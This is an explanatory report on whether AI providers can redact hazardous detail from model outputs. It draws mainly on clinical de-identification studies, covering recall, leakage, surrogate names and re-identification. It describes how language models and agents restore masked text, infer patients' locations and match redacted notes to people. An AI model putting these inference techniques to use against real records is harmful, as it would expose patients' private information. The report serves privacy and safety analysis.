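# Can redaction reliably remove hazardous information from AI outputs?

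## What redaction is and the three ways it fails

Redaction means removing part of a text so that the rest can be shared with someone who should not see all of it. A government department blacks out an informant's name before answering a freedom-of-information request, and a hospital removes patients' names from clinical notes before giving them to researchers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, defines redaction in *How do we avoid an accidental breach when redacting information?* (2025) as "permanently removing information from a copy of a document because you cannot disclose it". The original is kept intact. Replacing a word with a placeholder or a vaguer term also counts as redaction.

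The *residual context* is what stays in the copy, including the remaining words, what they imply, the layout, and even the size of a gap. The National Archives' *Redaction Toolkit*, written for British public bodies, warns that an electronic file can reveal how long a deleted passage was.

AI companies have a similar problem. A chatbot's answer about a virus may be mostly textbook biology but include one sentence that would help somebody cause serious harm. The question is whether a company can remove that sentence, the *hazardous detail*, and safely release the rest.

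### What a provider can do with a dangerous request

The bluntest option is refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on making refusals more constructive, describes training models to refuse as the most common approach to the problem so far. A provider can also let the model write an answer and have a separate filter block the whole thing. It can train the model to leave the hazardous detail out of its answer, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5 under the name "safe-completion". Or it can edit the answer afterward. Providers can combine these methods. For example, a diagram of GPT-5's safeguards in OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* includes both content filtering and post-processing.

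Refusing and blocking have the great advantage of leaving a reader almost no context to work from, but they also turn away the honest majority. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that a choice between full compliance and flat refusal suits "dual-use" subjects badly. These are subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where an answer to the same question can help a student or an attacker. A company that refuses all virology questions fails the student, but if it answers them all, it will sooner or later help an attacker. Releasing part of an answer is appealing for this reason.

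Editing a detail out of an answer is easier to check than leaving it out from the start, though the two may look the same to the user. An editor starts from a complete draft, so a checker can compare the two versions and count what was removed. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) takes this approach to the step-by-step records that AI agents produce, rewriting them to hide the private methods they contain. When a model omits a detail, there is no draft to compare, so nobody can be certain what the full answer would have contained. Omission is safer in one respect, because a detail the model never wrote cannot remain hidden in the answer's file.

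### A cake recipe with the temperature blacked out

In *Victoria sandwich*, a recipe from the British heritage charity the National Trust, a sponge bakes at 180°C in two 20cm tins for 20 to 30 minutes. As a harmless example of redaction, suppose the charity wanted to publish everything except the oven temperature.

The recipe gives that temperature three times in one line: 180°C, 160°C for a fan oven, and gas mark 4. Software that searches for figures in degrees would remove the first two and leave "gas mark 4", which many British cooks can convert without looking it up. This is a *missed item*, something that should have been removed but that nobody recognised. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) found that language models asked to remove identifying details from clinical notes tended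 to leave in local abbreviations, like "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. An *identifier* is any detail that names or singles out a person, and the models had not been told that these abbreviations helped to do that.

Now suppose the charity finds all three figures and draws a black rectangle over them. The figures may still be in the file because, as the ICO warns, drawing a shape on top of text does not delete the text. This is an *undeleted item*, which is hidden from view but still present. Paper has the same weakness, since a reader can sometimes make out words under marker pen by holding the sheet to the light. Office documents can also hold hidden information in places such as change histories, so The National Archives insist on removing it from the underlying data and not just from what the screen displays.

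Finally, suppose the charity does everything properly and no trace of the temperature remains. The page still names the cake, the tins and the baking time, so anyone who has made a few sponges can fill in 180°C from memory. Someone who has never baked can find the temperature in Mary Berry's *Victoria Sponge Sandwich*, which uses tins of the same size and bakes for about 25 minutes. The temperature is an *inferred item*, meaning that it is gone from the text but a reader can work it out from the residual context and *outside knowledge*, which is whatever the reader already knows or can look up.

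Official redactors have long known that readers can infer deleted information. In an example from The National Archives, one paragraph of a report mentions "overt sources" and the next mentions "covert sources". Both phrases must be deleted, because readers could infer the second from the first. Readers can also draw on knowledge from outside the document. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the example of a woman's custody battle, which implies a divorce to anyone who knows how custody battles come about, even if the text doesn't mention one.

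The three failures need different remedies. Better searching deals with missed items and proper deletion deals with undeleted ones, and both leave the recipe just as easy to cook from. To stop the inference, the charity would have to cut details that are harmless in themselves (the baking time, then the tins, then the name of the cake) until it had no recipe left. The National Archives advises withholding the whole document if redaction would reduce it to nonsense, which for an AI provider means going back to refusal.

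How much a reader can infer also depends on how ordinary the missing fact is. A reader can easily infer 180°C because other recipes repeat it. If the charity's chef had discovered that sponge rises best at an unusual temperature, the reader wouldn't find it in other cookbooks. The type of cake gives only a "very broad approximation" of the right setting, according to Tasting Table's *How Cake Type Impacts Your Choice In Baking Temperature*. But that may be enough to bake an edible cake, and a reader who wants the result more than the exact figure can try again.

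### Scoring a redaction

Most studies report *recall*, the share of the items needing removal that the redactor removed, and *precision*, the share of its removals that were needed. If a note contains 20 identifiers and a program deletes 18 of them along with 6 harmless words, its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its precision is 18/24, or 75%. Deleting harmless words, called *over-redaction*, makes the text less useful.

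Redaction tools often gain recall at the expense of precision, or the reverse. On 100 notes from a children's cancer service, Palacios and colleagues found that simple pattern-matching reached 57.4% recall at 96.4% precision, so it rarely deleted anything wrongly but missed over two fifths of what it should have removed. Adding a general-purpose name recogniser raised recall to 77.3% but cut precision to 34.4%, with 7,832 needless deletions, because the recogniser kept labelling drugs, diagnoses and body parts as names. The researchers rank recall first because a missed identifier may breach somebody's privacy, while a needless deletion only makes the note less useful. Even a tool with 98% recall would miss more than 100 of the 5,322 items that annotators had marked in those notes.

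Recall's larger limitation is that it only counts items somebody listed in advance. A program could delete every listed identifier, score 100%, and still release a text from which a neighbour could name the patient. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers in the field often check only for explicit identifiers and overlook subtler clues in the remaining text.

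*Leakage* is meant to capture what recall misses, by measuring how much more a reader knows about the removed material after reading the redacted text than before. Suppose a baker who knows only that a page contains a cake recipe thinks there is a 40% chance that the oven temperature is 180°C, and raises that to 85% after reading the redacted page. Her confidence has risen by 45 of the 60 percentage points that separated it from certainty. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a fraction of this kind, which here would be 0.75. Comparing her confidence before and after avoids counting what she already knew as leakage.

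However, a low leakage score does not prove that the information is gone, because it may only show that one reader was confused. Duong and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad editing rule. They took short clinical case descriptions and, instead of deleting the words that revealed a patient's sex, replaced them with their opposites, such as "she" for "he" and "wife" for "husband". A language model guessing the patients' sex was misled in 74% of cases, so the swapped text got the best privacy score of all the versions they compared on the same cases. When they told the model about the swap, its average confidence in the right answer rose from about 25% to 77% on the same text.

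### Why the reader matters

How much a redacted text leaks therefore depends on who reads it. An expert baker can fill in the blacked-out recipe unaided, a novice may need a second cookbook, and a novice with a chatbot can ask it. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* calls this the "whose hands?" question, since the same data can be anonymous to the public but identifiable to a colleague or a relative. Its standard test uses a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with a reason to investigate and access to the internet, libraries and public records. The guidance now lists generative AI chatbots among this intruder's likely sources.

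*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) measures how much outside knowledge helps to restore redacted text. A language model tried to restore the masked personal details in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and only the documents it could consult changed between tests. With no documents, it restored under 1% of the masked passages exactly. With related court papers and some machine-written articles about the cases, it restored 11%. Adding the unmasked text of other judgments raised this to 14%, and adding the original of the judgment being restored raised it to 66%. The last increase is unsurprising, because that test represents a reader who can get an unredacted copy. The earlier figures may also be somewhat inflated, because the judgments are public and the model could have seen them in training.

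The evidence is less settled on how far AI models close the gap between novices and experts. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. On three of the four test sets that had expert scores for comparison, the novices with models also beat experts with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory, where access to AI did not raise the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks. It did help with some steps, and so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a difference. Together, these results suggest that a model can give a novice missing facts much more readily than practical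 skill. This is a particular problem for redaction, because the facts it removes are the kind of help a model can most readily supply.

### What "reliably" means, and why the evidence comes from privacy

A redaction is reliable if the redactor has found every item that needed to be removed, the released file no longer contains any of them, and the reader cannot work any of them out from what remains. State Records of South Australia holds public bodies to almost the same standard, requiring that the reader be unable to see the removed text or "guess" it.

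This test is stricter than privacy law. The ICO asks only that the risk of identifying someone be "sufficiently remote", accepts that it may never reach zero, and does not treat a lucky guess about a person's identity as a disclosure. That seems right for identities, where a guess that nobody can confirm does limited damage. But a baker can confirm a guess about an oven temperature by baking. Technical details can often be tested in this way, although testing a guess about something dangerous may take money, equipment and skill that most people lack. A redaction that fails the strict test can therefore still be worth making, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard against serious harm.

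Much of the evidence on whether redaction passes this test concerns people's identities rather than weapons, because researchers have mostly measured redaction in privacy work. The work on removing identifiers that Charpentier and Lison cite goes back to 1996. Researchers in this field have texts with every identifier marked, agreed scores, and a long record of public failures. In 2006, for instance, Netflix released the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, believing they were anonymous, and researchers identified known users by comparing the ratings with a public film website. The record for procedures is very short. Xu and colleagues describe their 2026 set of 75 tasks as the first benchmark for protecting the know-how in AI agents' records, and it covers specialist working methods, none of them hazardous. Part of the reason is probably that nobody could responsibly publish instructions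 for a weapon with the hazardous details marked, as privacy researchers can do with the identifiers in a court judgment.

Results from privacy studies don't apply directly to hazardous detail. A name or a case number is close to arbitrary, so it is hard to guess without a document that contains it. In the court judgments, Charpentier and Lison found that their model restored no direct identifiers, such as names, when it had nothing to consult. It did better on *indirect identifiers*, details like a nationality or an occupation that are harmless alone but help to single someone out in combination, and the gap widened as it got more to read. A technical value seems closer to an indirect identifier, and is often even easier to guess, because it has to fit the chemistry or biology around it and other people may have published it. If so, the success rates from privacy studies may understate how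 much a knowledgeable reader could restore in a redacted technical answer. However, restoring a technical value does less immediate harm than restoring a name, because someone still has to do the work of using it.

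## Clinical notes: the identifiers that removal tools miss

Doctors record much of what they know about a patient in prose notes, which medical researchers want to read. A large hospital has too many notes to remove the identifiers by hand, so it uses software.

### What American law asks hospitals to remove

In the United States, the rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Guidance from the federal health department, HHS, describes two ways for a hospital to comply.

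Under *Safe Harbor*, the hospital removes 18 categories of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. They include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, licence plates, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The hospital can keep the year of a visit but not the day or month, and it must change any age over 89 to "90 or older". It must also remove places smaller than a state, although it can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last category is a catch-all for "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone.

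Under *expert determination*, a person with suitable statistical training decides what to remove. The expert must conclude that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and document the reasons. HHS sets no number for "very small" and accepts that the risk is "not zero" under either method. Even so, once a hospital has satisfied one of them, HIPAA no longer restricts what anybody does with the text.

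Safe Harbor is fairly easy to apply to a form with a box marked "date of birth". In free text, a program may have to work out whether "5/97" is a date or a ratio, an example HHS gives. HHS would let a hospital keep an unexplained "Newark, NJ" in a patient's intake notes, because nobody can tell whether it refers to the patient's home or the scene of a car crash. It also doesn't require hospitals to remove doctors' names, though many tools do.

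A tool's recall depends on which details the researchers count as identifiers. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Llama 3.3 to remove patients' details from rheumatology referral letters but keep the doctors' details. Its recall was 99%. When the researchers rescored 100 of the letters as if doctors' and clinics' details should also have been removed, recall fell to 81%.

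### What the tools missed in 100 cancer notes

Palacios and colleagues used children's cancer notes from 96 patients at Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers. Nearly three quarters were dates, and most of the rest were names. The annotators also looked for local identifiers such as hospital abbreviations, which the researchers place under Safe Harbor's catch-all category.

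The researchers then ran four conventional tools and eight language models on the notes. At first they told the models only about the Safe Harbor categories. The table shows the four conventional tools and four of the models, with the number of identifiers each left behind, calculated from its recall.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Identifiers left in the 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching | 57.4% | 96.4% | about 2,270 |
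| TiDE (Stanford's de-identification tool) | 75.9% | about 80% | about 1,280 |
| Pattern-matching plus a general name recogniser | 77.3% | 34.4% | about 1,210 |
| OpenMed PII (a smaller specialised model) | 80.1% | 69.4% | about 1,060 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | about 88% | about 370 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% | 211 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% | about 165 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% | about 90 |

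The comparison is slightly unfair to TiDE. Stanford normally gives it a list of each patient's real details to search for, but Palacios and colleagues withheld the list so that every tool had the same input. Even without it, TiDE had the highest recall, 97.6%, on a second set of 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, where most identifiers were ordinary names and dates. The language models did better on identifiers that are recognizable only in context. In the cancer notes, for example, TiDE found fewer than half of the phone numbers, many of which were pager codes and internal extensions that didn't look like phone numbers.

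The models had their own weakness with local identifiers, which made up 61 of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet 4.6 missed: 38 abbreviations for institutions, 15 names of buildings or facilities (such as "Mark Wallace Tower"), and eight department or clinic codes. HHS had warned hospitals that acronyms known only to a few employees can lead a redactor to delete too much or too little.

To reduce these misses, the researchers added four categories to the instructions: staff names next to professional titles, pager numbers, names and abbreviations of institutions, and names of buildings. Sonnet 4.6's local misses fell from 61 to 13. Another hospital would probably see a smaller improvement, because the researchers chose the categories after studying the model's mistakes on the same notes. Most of the problem also remained. The other 150 misses were more ordinary identifiers, and overall recall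 rose only from 95.8% to 97.5%.

Palacios and colleagues also tried 14 arrangements in which models reviewed their own output, audited one another or voted. None achieved a better balance of recall and precision than one model with good instructions, partly because the models made some of the same mistakes. The four best shared about a fifth of their misses, mostly incomplete dates and local identifiers, which a vote among them couldn't catch.

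Leaving "TCH" in a note hardly matters in this case, since the published paper names the hospital. It would matter more in a collection drawn from many hospitals, because a hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment may together identify one child. Other misses are serious wherever they occur. *ClinFly*, a paper on a program that translates and de-identifies medical reports, describes a test in which the program removed 443 of 449 identifiers from 50 reports, a recall of 99%. Three of the six misses were place names such as "Paris" and the other three were a mother's maiden name, but both kinds count equally toward recall.

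### Identifiers that the human experts missed

Recall is measured against the annotators' labels, which were incomplete here. While checking the models' apparent mistakes, Palacios and colleagues noticed that many seemingly needless deletions had removed real identifiers that the annotators missed. They counted 414 possible missed identifiers across the 100 notes, including codes for particular operating rooms.

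An expert reviewed, in context, 49 items that the answer key had left unmarked in the ten notes where it and the models disagreed most. All 49 were genuine identifiers. They involved only 22 different terms, but some appeared repeatedly, and marking every appearance in the ten notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531.

With the first set of instructions, Sonnet 4.6's recall on those ten notes had been 97.2%. Against the corrected key it was 84.7%, with no change in how the model worked. With the local categories named in the instructions, recall reached 98.0%.

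These ten notes were deliberately chosen as the worst cases, so the drop would be smaller across the whole collection. Nobody has reviewed the other 365 candidates, and some may be harmless. But the correction could only find identifiers that at least one model had flagged. If the annotators and the models all overlooked a term, the tools are not penalized for missing it. An AI company that tests a filter for hazardous detail has the same problem, because it also needs experts to decide in advance what the filter should catch.

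### From recall to clean notes

Any identifier left in the notes matters to the patient, even if a tool's recall is 96%. The 100 cancer notes contained about 53 identifiers each, so a tool that misses 4% of them leaves about two in the average note.

If each miss is independent of the others, a tool with recall *r* has a chance of *r*ⁿ of removing all *n* identifiers in a note. At 99% recall and 53 identifiers per note, about 59% of notes (0.99⁵³) would be completely clean.

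| Recall | Identifiers left per note | Notes with none left, if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.1 | 11% |
| 98.3% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 99.98% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even if a tool removed 99.9% of identifiers, a release of 100,000 such notes would include about 5,000 that still contained at least one. A patient with a long illness may have many notes, and the chance that 20 notes would all be free of identifiers is only about 35%.

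In practice, misses cluster in certain notes. If they were independent, DeepSeek V3.2, with 98.3% recall, would have left about 40% of the notes clean. It left about 60% clean, because its 90 or so misses were concentrated in about 40 notes. No model in the study left more than 65% clean.

One reason is that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads a hospital's abbreviation as a medical term once, it will probably do so throughout the note. Palacios and colleagues found that recall was lowest on notes with many local identifiers.

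The other reason is that some notes contain far more identifiers than others. Three of the 100 had none, while the ten that the expert reviewed had about 153 each. This unevenness raises the number of clean notes even when misses are independent. Suppose that half of a hospital's notes had six identifiers and half had 100, which keeps the average at 53. At 99% recall, about 94% of the sparse notes and 37% of the dense ones would be clean, or 65% overall instead of 59%. The dense notes, which are less likely to be clean, probably belong to the patients with the longest and most distinctive medical histories.

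The number of identifiers in a document can matter more than small differences between tools. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, tested a program for Dutch medical reports that had 98.5% recall, almost the same as DeepSeek's. The reports had only about five identifiers each, and the program removed every identifier from 930 of 980 reports, or 95%. The formula predicts 93%. A recall figure from short documents therefore makes a tool look far more reliable than it will be on long ones.

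### What high recall costs

A program can reach perfect recall by deleting everything. The practical question is how much useful text it has to sacrifice for each extra identifier. In the cancer notes, DeepSeek V3.2 removed about 120 more identifiers than Sonnet 4.6, but it made 2,264 needless deletions to Sonnet's 679. That is about 13 extra needless deletions for each extra identifier. (Some of these "needless" deletions were correct, given the gaps in the answer key.)

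The models most often wrongly flagged clock times, laboratory results, drug doses, ages under 90, words for family relationships, and clinical abbreviations. Palacios and colleagues listed these in the instructions as things to keep, with examples. Precision improved in all seven models that produced usable output, by 5.4 percentage points on average. For Sonnet 4.6, the new instructions lowered recall only from 97.5% to 96.9%. Better instructions can therefore reduce the loss of precision that comes with high recall, though they didn't eliminate it.

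Every needless deletion lowers precision equally, whether the lost word is "the" or the name of a drug. Aghakasiri and colleagues examined how often these deletions changed medical facts. They used the rheumatology letters and 2,000 hospital discharge summaries from a public American database, with invented identifiers in place of the originals. For three tools on each collection, they drew a random sample of 500 wrongful removals, and a computer scientist and a physician checked each one by hand. A removal counted as clinically relevant if it altered something like a diagnosis, a dose or an instruction. One of their examples is deleting "stop" from "stop smoking".

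In the letters, between 14 and 89 of the 500 removals changed a clinical fact, depending on the tool. In the discharge summaries, the range was 252 to 444. Physicians rated most of these changes as severe, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The figures for the letters are lower partly because many of the details wrongly removed from them were about doctors and clinics, which the researchers had wanted to keep but which carry little medical meaning.

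In the letters, 89 of Llama 3.3's 500 sampled wrongful removals damaged a clinical fact, the worst rate of any tool. That rate is misleading on its own because Llama made only 2,404 wrongful removals in 204 letters, while the tool with the best rate, a combination of two older programs, made 29,609. Extrapolated from the samples, the damage comes to about two clinical facts per letter for Llama and about four for the older programs. Llama did much worse on the discharge summaries, damaging about 13 facts per summary by the same estimate.

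Builtjes and colleagues had a better result. Their program marked 6,734 items for replacement in 1,320 Dutch reports, and only 110 of those items had nothing to do with an identifier. They had trained the program on 3,941 marked reports, mostly from radiology and pathology, where the wording is fairly predictable. High recall with little damage seems possible when the documents are short and similar and someone has already marked many of them. An AI company has a harder task, since users can ask a chatbot about anything.

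Such damage also matters more in a chatbot's answer than in a research copy of a medical note, because the patient's doctor still has the original note. A chatbot's user normally sees only the edited answer, so a filter that deleted the word "stop" from medical advice could itself cause harm.

### Replacing identifiers with realistic fakes

No tool finds every identifier, so some hospitals replace the ones that are found with invented details, to make the missed ones harder to recognise. Researchers call this method "hiding in plain sight". If a note reads "[NAME], aged [AGE], came in with her brother Callum", the placeholders show that a program has already removed the identifiers it recognised, so Callum is probably a real name that it missed. If the note instead reads "Mrs Okafor, aged 58, came in with her brother Callum", with an invented surname and age, a reader has no obvious way to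 tell which name is real.

According to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*, Stanford's hospital runs TiDE and then replaces the identifiers it finds with fake ones, so TiDE's recall alone understates the protection patients get.

*Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2013) reported an early test of the method and suggested that it could raise the effective removal rate of tools with 94% to 98% recall to above 99%, if the test's results held for those tools. With a tool that has 94% recall, readers would then spot fewer than one in six of the identifiers it missed.

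Readers did better in a 2020 experiment, in which four people searched 200 clinical documents for real identifiers among the fakes. On average they found about 27% of the real identifiers, and 37% of their guesses were right. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* therefore reports that the method hides about 70% of leftover identifiers from human readers. At that rate, a tool would need about 96.7% recall to reach Carrell and colleagues' 99%. In notes as dense with identifiers as the Texas ones, a tool with 96% recall would still expose more than one identifier for every two notes. Readers who worked at the institution that produced the documents found more than outsiders did, 32% against 22%, presumably because they knew its staff and habits.

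The newest test is more encouraging. Builtjes and colleagues gave five Dutch readers, all clinical researchers or radiology trainees, 100 reports in which their program had replaced identifiers with fakes. Half of the reports contained something the program had missed. The readers knew to look for real identifiers but not which reports had them. The best reader found three of the 21 leftover identifiers, the worst found none, and all five together found five. Each reader also flagged between 24 and 55 harmless items. The reports contained 1,039 fakes, about 50 for every real leftover, and no reader did better than chance.

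With only 21 identifiers to judge by, the best reader's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 36%, a range that includes the 27% from the earlier experiment. Before the test, one of the researchers also set aside 32 of the 50 reports with misses because the fragments left in them, such as a single digit from a date, were judged too small to notice. That seems reasonable, but an independent judge would have been better. The readers were also looking for identifiers that seemed real, whereas a relative or colleague who already knew the patient's name would recognise it.

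The fake details also have to fit the local population. Builtjes and colleagues wrote their own software to generate fake Dutch details because any real Dutch name left in the notes would stand out among English ones. When the hospital described it, Stanford's system chose fake names that matched the sex of the originals but not their ethnic origin, which could make some patients' real names more conspicuous than others.

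Fake names can also make a single miss more damaging. Existing systems usually give a person the same invented name throughout, which keeps the text readable. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* warns that one missed mention of the real name can then weaken the protection of the others. Varying the fake names reduces this risk but makes the notes harder to follow. Builtjes and colleagues' program was also unreliable at recognising patients mentioned only by first name in a doctor's letter, so the missed names may include those that matter most.

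This method would be hard to apply to hazardous detail. A researcher studying cancer treatment loses nothing if Mrs Okafor's real name was something else. But an AI answer with a false temperature or dose would mislead an honest student, and might injure someone who relied on it. Someone with bad intentions could compare the false figure with other sources, or try it and find that it didn't work.

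Hospitals do not always rely on the edited text alone. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review of the evidence, describes British "secure data environments", controlled systems in which approved researchers can work with de-identified notes. If the software misses a name there, few people can see it, and they are accountable for what they do with it. A public chatbot sends its answers to anyone who asks, so anything the redaction misses reaches the user immediately. Even when every identifier has been removed, the medical details in a note may still identify the patient.

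## Clinical notes and police reports: what can be inferred after the identifiers are gone

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing identifiers can't make a clinical note anonymous, however well the software works. In its example, a hospital's software has removed every identifier from a note, including the date of birth and ZIP code, and the remaining text mentions only that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can still tell that the patient is a woman of childbearing age. She probably also lives somewhere prosperous, since dressage is expensive.

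### How a diagnosis points to an address

The argument starts with a causal diagram. Who a person is affects her ZIP code, her medical history and her hobbies, and all of these can end up in her notes. Redaction removes the ZIP code but leaves the medical history and the hobbies. A reader can therefore infer from a hobby what kind of person has it, and from that the kind of place where such people live. Statisticians call this indirect route a backdoor path.

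The diagram shows that a leak is possible but not how large it is. To measure it, Jiang and colleagues collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and ran them through Philter, a widely used tool for removing identifiers. They then trained a small language model to predict which New York borough each patient lived in, with "other" as a sixth option.

They scored the predictions by *AUC* (area under the curve). For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one from Brooklyn and one from elsewhere, the AUC is the chance that the model rates the Brooklyn patient as more likely to live in Brooklyn. A model that guesses at random scores 50, and one that always ranks the pair correctly scores 100. An AUC of 78 does not mean that the model names the right borough 78% of the time.

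The model scored 58.57 from the diagnosis alone, 78.35 from the scrubbed note, and 82.78 from the full note with its identifiers. The scrubbed notes therefore kept about 28 of the 33 points by which the full notes beat guessing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from material that hospitals consider safe to share.

That conclusion is probably right in direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A home address should reveal the borough, so a score of only 83 on the full notes suggests that many had no address to remove, or that the model used it poorly. Philter may also have missed some street or clinic names, and the experiment would count correct answers based on them as inference. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the signal to non-medical details such as hobbies, but the scrubbed notes also contain medicines, test results and past illnesses. The diagnosis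 figure is the easiest to interpret, and it is only modestly better than guessing.

### From a borough to a patient

Even Staten Island, the smallest borough, has nearly half a million residents, so a borough alone identifies nobody. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the model predict five more facts: the patient's sex, the year and the month of the note, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than the median, and whether the insurance was public or private. They then searched a patient database for everyone who matched all six predictions and picked one person at random. The attack failed if any prediction was wrong. If all six were right and 50 people matched, it had a 1 in 50 chance of picking the right patient.

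The attacker could also accept more than one value for a fact, such as the model's two most likely boroughs. This makes the group larger but more likely to include the right patient. Jiang and colleagues tried all 5,760 combinations of such choices, and the best one identified the right patient 0.34% of the time (about once in 290 attempts). An attacker who guessed the most common value for each fact would succeed at most 0.0091% of the time (about once in 11,000).

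The experiment makes the attack easier than it would normally be. The attacker has the complete patient database and many identified notes from the same hospital to train on. A dishonest employee or a thief might have both, but most outsiders would have neither. Still, the model beat chance on every fact after training on only 1,000 notes. Two of the six facts, the patient's sex and the year, were hardly secret because Safe Harbor lets a hospital keep them.

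Other features make the attack weaker. The model was BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest current models. The final random pick also wastes evidence. If 50 women match the predictions and one of them competes in dressage, a human investigator would use that detail instead of choosing at random. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI agents can now do some of this work, by using them to name people from their online writing. The 0.34% is therefore an estimate for an attacker with excellent access and poor skills, and it could be too high or too low for a real one.

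Jiang and colleagues reject 0.34% as a safe level of risk. They calculate that, at that rate, an attack would expose about 170 patients in MIMIC-IV, a large research collection from a Boston hospital, and more than 800,000 people among the 278 million Americans who live in cities. The second figure doesn't follow from their experiment, which tested the attack on the notes of about 17,000 patients. In a database ten times as large, about ten times as many people would match each set of predictions, so a random pick would succeed about a tenth as often. To reach 800,000, the attacker would need a separate patient list for each of a great many collections as small as the one in the study.

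Their other objection, that an average of 0.34% hides large differences between patients, is stronger. Somebody who shares all six facts with four other people is much easier to identify than somebody who shares them with 400. Jiang and colleagues worry particularly about patients with rare medical histories. But this attacker would be wrong more than 99% of the time and could not tell from the method alone which names were right.

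Researchers have disagreed for years about whether de-identification works. Narayanan and Felten (2014) wrote in *No silver bullet*, a reply to a report defending de-identification, that there was no evidence that it worked in theory or in practice. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, describes a recent experiment that measured detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same clinical documents. Maier writes that replacing identifiers has become "very safe" if a hospital combines enough detection programs, but spends most of the article qualifying that claim.

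HIPAA requires the risk to be "very small" but doesn't give a number, so it doesn't settle whether 1 in 290 is acceptable. That risk seems tolerable if only vetted researchers can read the notes, but much less so if anyone can download them, because the hospital can't take them back when better models arrive. Jiang and colleagues recommend stricter access controls for riskier data.

### Counting facts instead of names

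Xin and colleagues measured how many facts about a patient an attacker could recover, whether or not the attacker learned a name. They used MedQA, a collection of American medical exam questions that each describe a patient. They split each description into individual claims and gave a simulated attacker three reworded claims. Software then searched the redacted descriptions for the best match, and a language model judged how much of the patient's original description the attacker could learn from that match.

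After Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal details had processed the records, the attacker could still recover 74% of the information, compared with 85% from unredacted records. Even the unredacted figure fell short of 100%, partly because the search sometimes found the wrong patient. The 74% is less bad than it sounds because exam questions contain few names or addresses to remove, and much of what the attacker recovered was symptoms and test results, which a hospital sharing notes for research would want to keep.

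More worryingly, the attacker's software picked the correct cleaned record 79% of the time when given three randomly chosen facts. The rate was 62% with the opening facts of each description, usually the patient's age, sex and main complaint. This is a more realistic test, since a neighbour wouldn't normally know somebody's laboratory results. The attacker could infer about 20% of the record from the three facts alone, before any search. Allowing for that, the cleaned records revealed roughly two thirds of what the attacker didn't already know.

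Xin and colleagues also tested stronger methods. To measure how much each one reduced the descriptions' usefulness, they had a language model answer the exam questions using the altered versions.

| What happened to the patient descriptions | Information the attacker could recover | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 85% | 69% |
| Cleaned by Microsoft's tool | 74% | 67% |
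| Rewritten by GPT-4o over three rounds of guessing and removing personal traits | 47% | 62% |
| Replaced with synthetic descriptions under differential privacy | 10% | 42% |
| Deleted entirely | not applicable | 44% |

Microsoft's tool barely reduced the descriptions' usefulness because names don't help answer a medical question. GPT-4o's rewriting gave more protection but reduced usefulness more, since it also altered details such as age and occupation that can bear on a diagnosis. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect the result, usually by adding random noise. It gave by far the best protection, but the synthetic descriptions were less useful than no description at all. In one of them, produced under a stricter setting than the one in the table, a young man was in good general health with no abnormalities on examination,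 but also had tenderness all over his back and limbs. Some of this incoherence is probably due to GPT-2, the 2019 model that wrote the descriptions, and a newer model might do better.

In an earlier study, *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) correctly matched redacted notes to real patients far more often than Jiang and colleagues did. They used records of heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York, and trained a model to match each redacted note to a patient profile, which could include a birth date, an address and a record number. Even after the best of three removal tools had masked over 20% of the text, the model matched about 9% of the notes to the right person in a database of several thousand.

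The gap between 9% and 0.34% probably has several causes. Morris and colleagues searched a fairly small database, had more detailed profiles to match against, and chose for each patient a note with many identifying details near the beginning. When they had instead used each patient's first note, an early version of their model matched only 5%, even in training.

About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes depended on indirect identifiers. In one case, age, sex and city were enough to identify the patient, because nobody else in the database shared all three. Better detection of names would not have protected that patient, but it might have helped prevent some of the other matches, where the tools may have missed identifiers.

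### Removing race from police reports

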